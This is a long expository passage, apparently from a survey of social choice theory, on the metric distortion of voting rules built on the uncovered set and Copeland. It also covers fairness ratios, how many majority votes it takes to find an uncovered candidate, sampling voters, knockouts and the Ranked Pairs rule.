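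Sauermann (2021), in *Prosociality in Majority Decisions*, ran an experiment to separate the two explanations. He kept the uncovered set at the same size and in the same place, and varied whether the policies with roughly equal payoffs lay inside it. The set contained 94% of committee decisions when those policies were inside it and 4% when they were outside. Sauermann also doubts that people reason as far ahead as the theory requires, and points out that researchers took more than two decades to produce an algorithm that could locate the set even in simple cases. That comparison seems unfair, and much weaker evidence than the experiment, since a committee member only has to anticipate the remaining votes, not map the whole plane.

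The committees' choices may well lie in the uncovered set for their members' true preferences. Researchers computed the set from the payments, as if each member cared only about their own, but members who also care about equality have different preferences. Accounting for this would give up the theory's practical advantage, which was that one could predict outcomes from ideal points without knowing how much people care about one another.

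### Central outcomes and total cost

None of this evidence concerns social cost. In the plane, with every point available, a central outcome often has a low social cost. The distances to the three voters add up to 6 at the centre of the triangle and to about 6.9 at a corner, so every uncovered policy is within 16% of the minimum. The central point c has exactly the lowest social cost when one voter stands at c and the others pair off on opposite sides of it. The distances from a pair to a policy add up to the least when the policy lies on the segment between them, and c lies on all of these segments.

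With a short list of candidates, the more central candidate can have the higher social cost. In the 101-voter election described earlier, the median voter is one of the 51 who are slightly closer to W, so W is the more central candidate and the only uncovered one. Yet its social cost is nearly three times that of X. McKelvey's theorem limits how many yolk radii an uncovered policy can be from the yolk's centre, but a bound on distortion has to compare total distances and hold even in metric spaces that have no median lines.

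## Why any uncovered candidate costs at most five times the optimum

Let A be an uncovered candidate and B the candidate with the lowest social cost. If A beats B in a majority vote, then by the lemma on vote shares, A's social cost is at most three times B's. If A loses to B, then A beats some third candidate C who beats B. By the same lemma, A's social cost is at most three times C's, and C's is at most three times B's. A's social cost is therefore at most nine times the optimum, but the best possible factor is five.

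A's cost can't reach nine times B's, because the same voters decide A against C and C against B, and no arrangement of them makes both cost ratios equal three. C costs three times as much as B only if half the voters are at B and the other half are midway between B and C. A costs three times as much as C only if half the voters are at C, but the first arrangement puts no voters there.

### The two-step bound

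Anshelevich and colleagues proved the factor of five for simple majorities. Kempe later found the general formula. Suppose a share p of the voters prefers A to C and a share q prefers C to B, both greater than zero. Then

$$SC(A) \le \max\left(\frac{2}{p}-1,\ \frac{2}{q}+1\right) SC(B).$$

The proof below adapts one that Munagala and Wang gave for a particular pair of shares. Let D be the distance between A and B, and E the distance between C and B. The argument depends on which is larger.

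Suppose first that C is at least as far from B as A is, so E ≥ D. A voter who prefers C to B is at least E/2 away from B, for the same reason as in the lemma, and therefore at least D/2 away. There are qn such voters, so SC(B) is at least qnD/2. Any voter can reach A by way of B, so A costs each voter at most D more than B does. Hence

$$SC(A) \le SC(B) + nD \le \left(1+\frac{2}{q}\right)SC(B).$$

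The vote between A and C plays no part here. It matters when C is closer to B than A is, so that E < D. A voter v who prefers A to C then satisfies

$$D - d(v,B) \;\le\; d(v,A) \;\le\; d(v,C) \;\le\; d(v,B)+E.$$

The outer inequalities come from the triangle inequality and the middle one from the voter's preference. Comparing the two ends gives d(v, B) ≥ (D − E)/2. A voter who prefers C to B is at least E/2 from B, as before. A voter with both preferences ranks A above B and so is at least D/2 from B, which is exactly (D − E)/2 plus E/2. The two amounts can therefore be added up over all voters without counting anything twice:

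$$SC(B) \ge \frac{n}{2}\bigl(p(D-E)+qE\bigr).$$

The same chain of inequalities limits the extra cost of A. A voter who prefers A to C pays at most E more for A than for B, and any other voter pays at most D more. So

$$SC(A)-SC(B) \le n\bigl(pE+(1-p)D\bigr) = n\bigl((1-p)(D-E)+E\bigr).$$

Dividing one estimate by the other gives

$$\frac{SC(A)-SC(B)}{SC(B)} \le \frac{2(1-p)(D-E)+2E}{p(D-E)+qE} \le \max\left(\frac{2(1-p)}{p},\ \frac{2}{q}\right).$$

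The last step holds because D − E and E are nonnegative, and a ratio of two sums of nonnegative terms is at most the larger of the ratios between matching terms. Adding 1 to both sides gives the formula.

With p = q = 1/2, the two terms are 3 and 5, so A's social cost is at most five times B's. If both majorities are strict, p and q exceed one half and the factor is below five.

The formula can overstate the worst case. In the three-voter cycle from the beginning, both votes on the route from the winner to the optimum are two to one, so the formula gives 4, but the true maximum is 3. Some of the gap arises because the proof allows an extra cost of up to E for the voter who holds both preferences. That voter prefers the winner to the optimum and so has no extra cost.

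### Why the two terms differ

Kempe derived the formula in another way, which explains its two terms. Finding the distances that make SC(A) as large as possible while SC(B) equals 1 is a linear program, because the ballots and the triangle inequality restrict the distances through linear inequalities. Every linear program has a dual, a second program whose solutions each give an upper limit on the first program's maximum.

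Kempe turned the dual into a transport problem. Every voter starts with one token marked A, which can be split into fractions, and all tokens must end up marked B. Voters may hand tokens to one another, and a voter may change a mark from X to Y if they prefer X to Y. Handing over a token not yet marked B costs the giver and the receiver one unit each. Changing a mark to B costs the voter one unit. The highest total cost to any one voter is an upper bound on SC(A)/SC(B), whatever the distances are.

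In the two-step case, the voters hand their tokens to those who prefer A to C, who mark the tokens C and pass them to those who prefer C to B, who mark them B. Each voter in the first group handles 1/p tokens, and each in the second handles 1/q.

A voter who is only in the group that prefers C to B gives away one token, receives 1/q and marks 1/q, for a total of 1 + 2/q. A voter who is only in the group that prefers A to C already has one token, receives 1/p − 1 more and gives away 1/p, for a total of 2/p − 1. A voter who is in both groups can keep tokens instead of handing them back and forth, so their total never exceeds the larger of these two.

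When both votes are evenly split, the bound therefore depends on the vote between C and B. If 60% of voters prefer C to B, the bound falls from 5 to about 4.3, but if 60% prefer A to C and the vote between C and B is even, it stays at 5. A rule that uses the size of majorities can take advantage of this by requiring more than half of voters to prefer C to B and less than half to prefer A to C.

The same method works for longer chains in which each candidate beats the next by a majority. The factor is 3 for one arrow, 5 for two, and 2 more for each further arrow. This is a reason to choose from the uncovered set rather than the larger top cycle, whose members may need many arrows to reach the optimum.

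### An election that reaches five

On a line, put A at −2, B at 0 and C at 2. Half the voters are at 0 and half are at 1. The voters at 0 like B best and are equally far from A and C, so they may rank the candidates B, A, C. The voters at 1 are equally far from B and C, so they may rank them C, B, A. The voters' average distance is 1/2 to B and 5/2 to A, so A's social cost is exactly five times B's.

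A and C tie, as do C and B. If ties can go either way, A may count as beating C, and C as beating B, which makes A uncovered. One more voter who ranks the candidates A, C, B turns both ties into majorities. This voter can't be on the line, because the extra ballot creates a cycle, which can't happen when everyone is on a line. But the voter can be 2 units from every candidate without violating the triangle inequality. With 101 voters, the distances are as follows.

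| Voters | Ranking | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at 0 | B, A, C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 50 at 1 | C, B, A | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 off the line | A, C, B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Social cost | | 252 | 52 | 152 |

A beats C by 51 to 50, C beats B by 51 to 50, and B beats A by 100 to 1. A is uncovered, and its social cost is 252/52, or about 4.85, times B's. With 1,001 voters split in the same pattern, the ratio is about 4.98, and it approaches 5 as the electorate grows.

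Each candidate has one win here, so the Copeland rule elects A only if its tie-break favours A. We can remove that dependence by replacing C with three candidates at the same point whose majority votes against each other form a cycle. This is possible because each voter is equally far from all three and can rank them in any order. A now beats all three copies, each copy beats B and one other copy, and B beats only A. A is the sole Copeland winner with three wins, and its social cost is still 252, against 52 for B.

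### Majority votes alone cannot do better

The example also shows that no deterministic rule that uses only the winners of pairwise votes can guarantee a bound lower than five times the optimum. Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. The rule must return the same winner in every election with this tournament, since, as Goel and colleagues note, it cannot distinguish the three candidates. If it returns X, consider the 101-voter election, which has the same tournament with X as A, Y as C and Z as B. There the rule elects a candidate with 4.85 times the optimal cost, and the ratio approaches 5 in larger electorates. If the rule returns Y or Z instead, shifting the names along the cycle gives the same result.

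The Copeland rule therefore has a distortion of exactly five, as does any rule that uses majority votes alone to choose from within the uncovered set, including rules based on the Banks set, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set. These sets can be smaller than the uncovered set, but choosing from them doesn't improve the worst case, because a rule still has to elect someone from a three-way cycle.

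A rule needs more information or randomness to do better. In the example, B beats A by 100 to 1 and the other two majorities are as narrow as possible, so a rule that used the margins could reject A. Charikar and colleagues have a deterministic margin rule with distortion of at most 3.9312. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah (2020) proved in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* that full rankings allow a distortion of 3. Drawing one of the three candidates at random would also lower the expected ratio in this election to just under 3.

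### Rules that add up points

A factor of five is worse than three, the best factor a deterministic rule can guarantee, but with many candidates it is much better than what the most familiar voting rules guarantee. With m candidates, the Borda rule, for example, gives a candidate m − 1 points for every first place, m − 2 for every second place, and so on down to 0 for a last place, and elects the candidate with the most points. Its factor is 2m − 1, the same as plurality's.

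Suppose W is the Borda winner, X is another candidate, and a share s of the voters prefers W to X. Each of these voters gives W at most m − 1 points more than X, and each of the others gives X at least one point more than W. Since W has at least as many points as X in total, s(m − 1) ≥ 1 − s, which means s ≥ 1/m. By the one-step lemma, the cost of W is then at most 2m − 1 times that of X.

An election with four voters and four candidates reaches this limit. W, Y and Z share one location, and X is one unit away. Three voters stand at X and rank the candidates X, W, Y, Z. The fourth stands midway between the two locations and ranks them W, Y, Z, X. W and X both score nine points, so W can win on a tie-break. W's social cost is 3.5 and X's is 0.5, a ratio of seven. In a large electorate with the same proportions, one additional voter would break the tie in W's favour and barely change the ratio.

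But three out of four voters rank X first, so X is the Condorcet winner and any rule that chooses from the uncovered set elects it. The Borda rule can miss X because many voters rank W second even though they are one unit away from W.

Rules that use only part of each ballot can do even worse. The veto rule elects the candidate with the fewest last places, and k-approval gives one point to each of a voter's top k candidates. Anshelevich and colleagues show that the distortion of both can reach 2n − 1, where n is the number of voters.

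### The median voter

A few voters with very large distances can dominate the social cost. One alternative is to judge a candidate by its median cost, which is the median of the n voters' distances to it, or the larger of the two middle distances if n is even. The median distortion of a rule is the worst-case ratio between the median cost of its winner and the lowest median cost of any candidate.

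An uncovered candidate's median cost is also at most five times the optimum. Let b be B's median cost, so more than half the voters are within b of B. At least half prefer C to B, so some voter within b of B is no farther from C, which means C is within 2b of B. Likewise, some voter within b of B prefers A to C. This voter is at most 3b from C, and so at most 3b from A, which means A is within 4b of B. The voters within b of B are therefore within 5b of A, and they are more than half the electorate, so A's median cost is at most 5b. If A beats B directly, the same argument takes one step and gives 3b.

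Full rankings can lower the factor from five to three for the total cost, but they do not lower it for the median cost. The example below shows this for the median, using three voters' rankings and distances that obey the triangle inequality.

| Voter | Ranking | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C, B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | C, B, A | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | B, A, C | 3 | 1 | 3 |
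| Median cost | | 5 | 1 | 3 |

These are the ballots of the three-voter cycle with the names B and C swapped, so the candidates are symmetric. Whichever candidate a deterministic rule elects, some distances consistent with the ballots give that candidate five times the lowest median cost. No deterministic rule therefore has a median distortion below 5, and every rule that chooses from the uncovered set, including the Copeland rule, is as good as any deterministic rule on this measure. Plurality, Borda, veto and k-approval have unbounded median distortion when there are three or more candidates. In the four-voter Borda election, the median cost of X is 0 and that of W is 1.

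For a share α of the electorate, the percentile cost of a candidate is the smallest distance within which more than that share of the voters lie. The median is the case α = 1/2. The proof above needs only that more than half the voters are within b of B, so the bound of five holds whenever 1/2 ≤ α < 1.

For any α below one half, no deterministic rule can bound the ratio of the winner's α-percentile cost to the optimum. Goel and colleagues show this with two candidates and an even split. The half who prefer the winner may be one unit from both candidates, while the other half are one unit from the winner and a tiny distance ε from the loser. The winner's α-percentile cost is then 1 and the loser's is ε, so the ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks. This holds for every deterministic rule, whether or not it is based on majorities, because the even split is the only information it has for choosing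 between the two candidates.

When α is high, plurality has a lower worst-case factor than the Copeland rule. Anshelevich and colleagues prove that the Copeland rule's worst-case factor stays at 5 for every α from one half up. No deterministic rule can do better when α is between one half and two thirds, as the three-voter election shows. But plurality has a factor of at most 3 once α is at least (m − 1)/m, and no deterministic rule can get below 3 when α is at least two thirds.

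Plurality does well here because, with m candidates, at least 1/m of the voters rank its winner first. If more than a share (m − 1)/m of the voters are within b of the optimum, at least one of them ranks the plurality winner first and so is within b of the winner too. The winner is therefore within 2b of the optimum and within 3b of all those voters. This applies from about the 67th percentile with three candidates, but only from the 90th with ten. A town that cared mainly about the residents farthest from the chosen option might therefore prefer plurality to a majority-based rule if it had few options.

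### The worst-off voters

Two candidates can also have the same social cost but distribute it differently among voters. Suppose two voters are 1 and 3 units from one candidate, and both are 2 units from another. Both totals are 4, but most people would call the second candidate the fairer choice. Goel and colleagues measure fairness by adding up the k largest distances to a candidate, for each k from 1 to n. With k = 1 this is the distance of the worst-off voter, and with k = n it is the social cost. The fairness ratio of a rule is the largest factor by which its winner's sum exceeds the lowest sum of any candidate, over all k, all elections and all distances that fit the ballots.

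The fairness ratio of the Copeland rule, and of the other rules that choose from the uncovered set, is also 5. Goel and colleagues prove this by pairing voters. Let A beat C and C beat B, as before. At least half the voters prefer A to C, so each voter who prefers C to A can have a different partner who prefers A to C. Any voters left over are their own partners. Writing v′ for the partner of v, the triangle inequality and the partners' preferences give, for every voter,

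$$d(v,A) \le d(v',C) + d(v',B) + d(v,B).$$

Now add this up over the k voters who are farthest from A. They have k different partners, so each sum on the right is at most the sum of the k largest distances to the candidate in question. Writing S with a subscript k for that sum,

$$S_k(A) \le S_k(C) + 2\,S_k(B).$$

A similar pairing for the vote between C and B shows that the sum for C is at most three times the sum for B, and the two pairings together give a factor of five. The pairing works for every group size because it matches individual voters, whereas a comparison of averages would not show which voters bear the cost. When k = n, this argument is also a second proof that A's social cost is at most five times B's.

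The factor for a small group can be larger than the factor for the whole electorate. Suppose the median example has fifty copies each of voters 2 and 3, with the same distances, and one copy of voter 1 at distance 2 from every candidate. The total cost is 402 for A and 102 for B, a ratio of about 3.9. For the fifty worst-off voters, the total costs are 250 and 51, a ratio of about 4.9. Requiring a share other than one half lowers the distortion, but Munagala and Wang use almost the same distances to show that it cannot bring the fairness ratio below 5.

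A bound on the fairness ratio carries over to many other measures of cost. For example, we can give large distances extra weight by minimising the sum of squared distances. Dividing all of the winner's distances by five gives a sum of squares no higher than that of any rival, so the winner's own sum is at most 25 times the minimum. Goel and colleagues state that the bound carries over to every cost function that treats voters alike, is convex, is zero when all distances are zero, and never falls when a distance grows. A single majority-only rule is therefore within a fixed factor of the optimum for all of these measures at once, so no one has to decide beforehand how much weight the worst-off voters deserve. This property is stronger than the bound on social cost, and it holds only for deterministic rules. Picking a random voter's favourite candidate has an expected fairness ratio of 3, but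 its expected cost relative to the optimum is unbounded if the measure is the square of the total cost.

*Relating Metric Distortion and Fairness of Social Choice Rules* (Goel, Hulett and Krishnaswamy, 2018) shows that, for any ballots and any candidate, the fairness ratio is at least the distortion and at most the distortion plus 2. This result also covers rules that choose candidates outside the uncovered set. An uncovered candidate has distortion at most 5, so the result bounds its fairness ratio by 7, which is weaker than the bound from the pairing argument.

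The general link between distortion and the fairness ratio is more useful for committees, where each voter's cost is the sum of the distances to all the members. Suppose we elect a Copeland winner, remove that candidate and repeat until the seats are full. The committee's distortion is at most 5, because repeating any single-winner rule this way preserves the rule's distortion. By the general link, the committee's fairness ratio is at most 7. The paper gives no example in which the ratio exceeds 5.

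## Finding an uncovered candidate from a few majority votes

A town that uses the Copeland rule to choose among 100 proposals has to hold a majority vote on every pair, 4,950 in all. But the factor-of-five bound on social cost holds for any uncovered proposal, and the town can find one without holding most of those votes. Voters don't have to rank all 100 proposals either, because pairwise majority votes alone determine which proposals are uncovered.

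### Proving that a candidate is uncovered

In the election with ballots ABCD, DABC and BCDA, three results prove that D is uncovered: D beats A, A beats B, and A beats C. D therefore beats every rival either directly or through A, whatever happens in the other three votes. A list of results that proves a candidate is uncovered is called a certificate. The smallest certificate has m − 1 results, one defeat for each rival, either by the candidate or by someone the candidate beats. With fewer, some rival would have no recorded defeat and might be a Condorcet winner, and so the only uncovered candidate.

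Proving that X covers Y also takes m − 1 results. One shows that X beats Y, and for every other candidate Z, another shows either that X beats Z or that Z beats Y. In the example, B covers C because B beats C, B beats D and A beats C.

The difficulty is that nobody knows beforehand which votes will make up a certificate. Looking for a Copeland winner doesn't help, because finding one can require almost as much searching as finding a single arrow. If all candidates in a tournament have the same number of wins and one arrow is reversed, a single candidate then has the most wins, and finding it amounts to finding the reversed arrow among all m(m − 1)/2. Mande, Paraashar and Saurabh (2023), in *Randomized and quantum query complexities of finding a king in a tournament*, used this to prove that finding even one Copeland winner takes a number of votes of order m², meaning at least some fixed fraction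 of m², even for randomized methods that may sometimes be wrong.

### Dropping everyone whom v beats

Finding any uncovered candidate takes far fewer majority votes than finding a Copeland winner. A candidate who is uncovered among those who beat v is also uncovered in the whole election, by the same argument as in the proof that every losing candidate loses to an uncovered one.

After comparing v with everyone, we can drop v and all the candidates v beats, and continue the search among those who beat v. If nobody beats v, then v is the answer. But if v loses to everyone, a round of votes removes only v, and if that happens every time, the search uses all m(m − 1)/2 votes.

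Shen, Sheng and Wu (2003), in *Searching for Sorted Sequences of Kings in Tournaments*, avoid this by using some votes to choose v. They take a group of about √(2m) candidates and hold a vote between every pair in it, which takes about m votes. The average member of the group beats half of the other members, so the member with the most wins beats at least half. They choose this member as v, compare it with everyone outside the group, and repeat the procedure among the candidates who beat v.

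With four candidates, the group has three members, A, B and C. A beats both B and C, so A becomes v. A's remaining vote is against D, and D wins. Only D beats A, so D is uncovered. This took four of the six possible votes, and three of those four form the certificate given above. The method always produces a certificate with its winner, because the winner has beaten every v along the way, and every other dropped candidate has lost to one of them.

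With 100 candidates, the first group has 15 members. The 105 votes between pairs of its members find a candidate v that beats at least seven others in the group, and 85 more votes compare v with everyone outside it. The first round therefore takes 190 votes to remove at least eight candidates, but later rounds need fewer votes because fewer candidates remain.

In general, a round with m candidates takes fewer than 2m votes and removes at least about √(m/2) of them. If every round were as expensive as the first, √(2m) rounds would be enough, for a total of 2√2·m^(3/2) votes. Allowing for the shrinking field, Shen and colleagues bring the bound down to

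$$\frac{4\sqrt2}{3}\,m^{3/2} \approx 1.89\,m^{3/2}.$$

For 100 candidates the bound is 1,885 votes, or 38% of the 4,950 pairs, and adding up the rounds one by one gives a total below 1,500. For 1,000 candidates the bound is 12% of the pairs. With 16 or fewer candidates it exceeds the number of pairs, so the method is of little use for most political elections. It suits long lists of options that are expensive to compare, such as the drugs in Dey (2018), *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions*, where finding the better of two may take a clinical trial.

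### Choosing v at random

A random choice of v makes the search much cheaper and the method simpler. Abboud, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *From Donkeys to Kings in Tournaments*, draw v at random from the remaining candidates, compare it with all the others, and keep those who beat it. Every vote has one winner and one loser, so on average a random candidate beats half of the others. Each round therefore removes at least half of the remaining candidates on average, and the expected number of votes is at most

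$$m + \frac{m}{2} + \frac{m}{4} + \dots = 2m.$$

For 100 candidates, that is fewer than 200 votes. The average is over the random draws only, so it holds for every tournament, however people vote. Unlucky draws can lengthen the search, but the candidate it ends with is always uncovered. No method can do much better, since the certificate alone takes m − 1 votes.

Checking whether there is a Condorcet winner among m candidates takes at most 2m − ⌊log₂ m⌋ − 2 majority votes, where the brackets mean rounding down. A knockout contest leaves one possible Condorcet winner after m − 1 votes, and this candidate must then face everyone it has not yet met. For 100 candidates, the maximum is 192 votes, and Dey reports that no method can guarantee fewer.

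### How many votes a method without chance needs

The number of votes needed in the worst case is still unknown for methods that don't use chance. Shen and colleagues proved a lower bound by imagining an opponent who decides each result when the vote takes place, always in favour of the candidate with fewer wins so far.

Suppose the search ends with a candidate W who has d wins. When W won for the i-th time, the loser already had at least i − 1 wins, or the opponent would have decided the other way. The d candidates whom W beat therefore have at least 0 + 1 + … + (d − 1) wins between them, which is about d²/2. Each of the other candidates, roughly m of them, must have lost to one of these d, who have thus beaten about m/d of them each on average. By the same argument, those losers have about (m/d)²/2 wins for each of the d candidates, or m²/(2d) altogether. Every win is a vote, so the number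 of votes is at least about

$$\frac{d^2}{2}+\frac{m^2}{2d}.$$

This is smallest, of order m^(4/3), when d is about 0.8·m^(2/3). The exact version of the bound shows that with 100 candidates some tournaments require at least 285 votes.

The number of votes needed thus lies between order m^(4/3) and order m^(3/2), and nobody has improved either bound since 2003. Two papers from the autumn of 2026, one by Arora and Kumar and the other *A King for Almost Everyone* by Ismaili Alaoui, Lachish and Mande, still list the gap as open. Ismaili Alaoui and colleagues also point out that a closer analysis of the same opponent can't raise the lower bound, because an algorithm from 2022 finds an uncovered candidate against it with order m^(4/3) votes.

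They settle an easier version of the question, which asks only for a candidate who reaches almost all of the others, say 99% of them, by one or two arrows. They prove that order m^(4/3) votes are enough for any fixed percentage below 100, and an earlier lower bound shows that every method needs at least that order.

The idea is easiest to see in a simpler algorithm from 2022, which finds a candidate who reaches half of the candidates by at most two arrows. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates. The algorithm picks any 20 and holds all 190 votes among them. One of the 20 beats at least nine others, and these ten form a block with the winner of those nine votes as its representative. The algorithm removes the block and repeats until there are about 100 blocks, which takes about 19,000 votes. It then holds all 4,950 votes among the representatives. One representative beats at least half of the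 others, and so reaches everyone in their blocks by at most two arrows. The total is about 24,000 votes, compared with a bound of nearly 60,000 for finding a fully uncovered candidate.

The method for higher percentages needs only two batches of votes, and the first is fixed in advance. But its proof relies on a version of Szemerédi's regularity lemma, a theorem about large graphs whose constants are usually enormous, so the result establishes growth rates and does not give a practical method.

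Reaching almost every rival does not bound a candidate's social cost relative to the optimum. Suppose all voters are at B, and W beats every candidate except B. W then reaches every rival but B, and B has a social cost of zero, so the ratio of W's social cost to B's is unbounded. The factor of five depends on reaching the optimal candidate, and the votes don't determine which candidate that is.

Finding the whole uncovered set takes many more majority votes than finding one member. Dey proved that it takes order m² votes for m candidates, and Arora and Kumar note that the same holds for randomized methods. Only order m log m votes are needed if the top cycle has at most a fixed number of candidates.

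Abboud and colleagues found that the number of votes needed jumps at the fourth member of the uncovered set. If W₁ is uncovered but not a Condorcet winner, searching among the candidates who beat W₁ gives a second uncovered candidate, W₂. Searching among those who beat W₂ gives a third, which can't be W₁ because W₂ beats W₁. Three searches therefore find three members, but a fourth may lead back to W₁. Finding four or more members takes order m² votes, whether or not the algorithm uses randomness.

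### Asking a sample of the voters

Each majority vote has counted as one step so far, although it may involve thousands of people. A poll can replace it. If c randomly chosen voters compare A with B, then by Hoeffding's inequality the share in the sample differs from the true share by ε or more with probability at most

$$2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 c}.$$

For 95% confidence, this means 185 answers when the true split is 60–40, 738 when it is 55–45, and 18,445 when it is 51–49. These numbers don't depend on the size of the electorate, but they grow without limit as the split approaches 50–50, so no fixed sample size is enough for every vote.

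A wrong result can change who is uncovered. If a poll mistakenly recorded A as beating D in the four-candidate election, A would appear to be a Condorcet winner and D would drop out of the set. In *Margin of Victory for Tournament Solutions*, Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong counted how many results would have to change in general. Reversing a single result is enough to exclude some uncovered candidates, while others can withstand nearly m/2 reversals. Any covered candidate can enter the set after at most about log₂ m reversals. This is because every tournament has a group of about that size such that every candidate outside it loses to at least one member, and a candidate who beats everyone in the group is uncovered.

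The bound on social cost is much less fragile. A large sample gets only close votes wrong, and the two-step cost formula hardly changes when a recorded majority is really just under half. If every share in the sample is within five percentage points of the truth, each recorded win has the support of at least 45% of all voters, and the factor is at most 2/0.45 + 1, or about 5.44. If the error is at most one point, the factor is at most about 5.08.

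*Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information* (Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos, 2021) uses this argument to show that a sample of order log(m)/ε² voters gives a factor of at most 5 + ε with high probability. For 100 candidates, Hoeffding's inequality implies that 2,440 voters are enough to estimate all 4,950 pairwise vote shares simultaneously to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence.

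Fewer majority votes mean less work for these 2,440 people only with some methods. Ranking 100 candidates takes a person at least 525 comparisons, since there are 100! possible rankings and an answer can at best rule out half of those that remain. With a random v, each person in the sample answers fewer than 200 questions on average. The method of Shen and colleagues could require well over 1,000 per person, and asking everyone for a full ranking would then be quicker. That method saves effort only when different people take part in each vote, or when a comparison is a costly test that doesn't involve voters.

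Samples are seldom perfectly random, because some people don't respond and they may have something in common. Suppose a share ε of the voters never answers, and the winner W costs the others at most ℓ times as much as the optimum B. Each of the others could travel from W to B at a cost of d(v, W) + d(v, B). On average, the distance between W and B is therefore at most ℓ + 1 times what B costs them. A missing voter pays at most that distance more for W than for B, and the factor for the whole electorate is at most

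$$\ell + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}(\ell+1).$$

With ℓ = 5, the factor becomes 5.67 if a tenth of the voters are missing and 11 if half are. Anagnostides and colleagues give a two-candidate election that reaches the formula's value for ℓ = 3.

Another way to save effort is to ask each voter for only their k favourite candidates. Anagnostides and colleagues draw an arrow from X to Y whenever at least k/(3m) of the voters are known to prefer X to Y. They prove that some candidate reaches all the others by at most two arrows, and the two-step formula gives a factor of 6m/k + 1. With m = 100 candidates and k = 10, the factor is 61. Plurality, which needs only one name per ballot, already guarantees 199, so this bound improves on plurality's only when voters list at least four names. No deterministic rule using these ballots can guarantee a factor better than roughly 2m/k.

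These are worst cases, and the cost ratio can be much lower with actual ballots. In the Eurovision song contests from 2004 to 2008, each country gave points to its ten favourites among 24 or 25 finalists. Anagnostides and colleagues calculated each finalist's largest cost ratio over all distances consistent with those points. The winners' ratios were between 1.18 and 1.41, and no finalist had a lower ratio than that year's winner.

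### Knockouts

Each majority vote between two candidates has one loser, so after fewer than m − 1 votes among m candidates, at least two have never lost. All the voters may be located at either of them, which would make that candidate's social cost zero. Electing the other would then make the cost ratio infinite. Choosing at random doesn't help, because it will sometimes elect the wrong one.

One more vote makes a bound possible. In a knockout contest, candidates meet in pairs, the losers leave, and the winners form new pairs until one is left. This takes exactly m − 1 votes. Each loser lost to a candidate who advanced to the next round, so a chain of at most ⌈log₂ m⌉ majority wins (rounding up) leads from the overall winner to every other candidate. By Kempe's result on longer chains, a chain of k wins limits the cost ratio to 2k + 1. The knockout winner's social cost is therefore at most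 2⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1 times the optimum.

The bound for chains can't be lower. The line election that reached a factor of five, with half the voters at 0 and half at 1, extends to a chain of any length if the candidates stand at 0, 2, −2, 4, −4 and so on. Each candidate ties with the one before, and beats it if ties go to the later candidate. The first five candidates' average distances from the voters are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, so the cost ratios to the first candidate are 3, 5, 7 and 9. Anagnostides and colleagues used this arrangement to build a knockout that attains the bound when m is a power of two. This takes an unlucky set of pairings, and they suspect that pairing candidates at random would do considerably better.

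| Method, with 100 candidates | Majority votes | Cost ratio at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any method with too few votes | 98 or fewer | no bound |
| Knockout | 99 | 15 |
| Random v | fewer than 200 on average | 5 |
| Shen and colleagues | at most 1,885 | 5 |
| Copeland rule | 4,950 | 5 |

About a hundred extra votes thus lower the guarantee from 15 to 5, so there is little reason to stop after a knockout tournament when those votes can be held.

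### Challengers and incumbents

Sometimes an uncovered candidate can't be found this way, because the candidates don't all exist at the start. A legislature, for example, votes on each new bill against the law in force, and a rejected bill is usually no longer available when the next one arrives. *Stay or Switch?* (Fujii, Oh and Sakaue, 2026) models this as a series of rounds. The first candidate becomes the incumbent, and in every later round voters compare the incumbent with one new challenger. The rule keeps one of the two, and these comparisons are its only information about the voters' preferences.

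If the majority decides each round, the winner can be worse than any rule based on covering would allow. Suppose the four candidates from the earlier election appear in the order B, A, D, C. A beats B, D beats A, and C beats D, so C wins although all three voters prefer B to C.

After T rounds, the chain from the winner back to an earlier candidate can have up to T − 1 majority wins, so the cost ratio is at most 2T − 1. Fujii and colleagues show that this bound is tight, using the line of candidates at 0, 2, −2, 4 and so on, plus one voter who is equally far from all of them and turns each tie into a majority for the challenger.

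A rule that favours the incumbent does better in the long run. In round t, the challenger replaces the incumbent only if the share of voters who prefer the incumbent is at most 1/(4√t). The challenger needs at least 87.5% of the votes in round 4, 95% in round 25 and 97.5% in round 100. Fujii and colleagues prove that the cost ratio after t rounds is then at most 12√t − 3.

In the proof, several nearly unanimous changes of incumbent in a row can count as a single majority win. If the shares of voters who opposed them add up to at most one half, then at least half of the voters supported every change and therefore prefer the last candidate to the first. A lower threshold for the incumbent makes such series longer, but a challenger can then lose even if almost everyone prefers them, in which case the one-step lemma gives only a weak bound on the incumbent's cost. A threshold of order 1/√t balances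 the two effects.

The improvement appears only from round 34, when 12√t − 3 first falls below 2t − 1. No deterministic rule can do better than growth of order √T. Suppose there are k voters and k(k − 1) + 1 rounds, and in every round all but one voter prefer the challenger, with the voters taking turns as the exception. If the rule always switches, the new winner may be two units farther from the exception than the old one was in each round, until the final winner's social cost is 2k − 1 times the first candidate's. If the rule ever keeps the incumbent, the rejected challenger may be at the same point as k − 1 of the voters while all the other candidates share a point two units away. The ratio is again 2k − 1, which is 19 with ten voters and 91 rounds. Letting the rule bring back earlier losers doesn't change the order of growth.

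If a rule draws one voter at random before the first round and follows that voter's preference in every round, the bound on its expected cost does not depend on T. The expected cost is at most three times the optimum when the list of candidates is fixed in advance, and at most five times the optimum when later candidates may depend on who has won so far. Fujii and colleagues prove that no rule with the same information can guarantee a lower factor in either case. If the rule instead draws a new voter each round, each round adds a chance of switching to a candidate whom almost nobody wants, and in a large electorate the ratio can again come close to 2T − 1.

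## Using the size of majorities: the weighted uncovered set

A majority-only rule treats a 51–49 result and an 80–20 result as the same, although they imply very different bounds on social cost. If 51% of voters prefer A to B, the lemma on vote shares limits A's social cost to 2.92 times B's and B's to 3.08 times A's, so the bounds hardly favour either candidate. If 80% prefer A to B, the limits are 1.5 and 9. Margin rules can take this difference into account.

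### Putting the largest majorities first

One way to use margins is the Ranked Pairs rule, which goes through the pairwise votes from the most lopsided to the closest. For each vote, it draws an arrow from the winner to the loser unless that arrow would complete a cycle with earlier ones. It then elects the candidate with no incoming arrow. Anshelevich and colleagues proved that this rule has a distortion of at most 3 when no cycle in the majority tournament contains more than four candidates, and conjectured that the same bound holds for every election.

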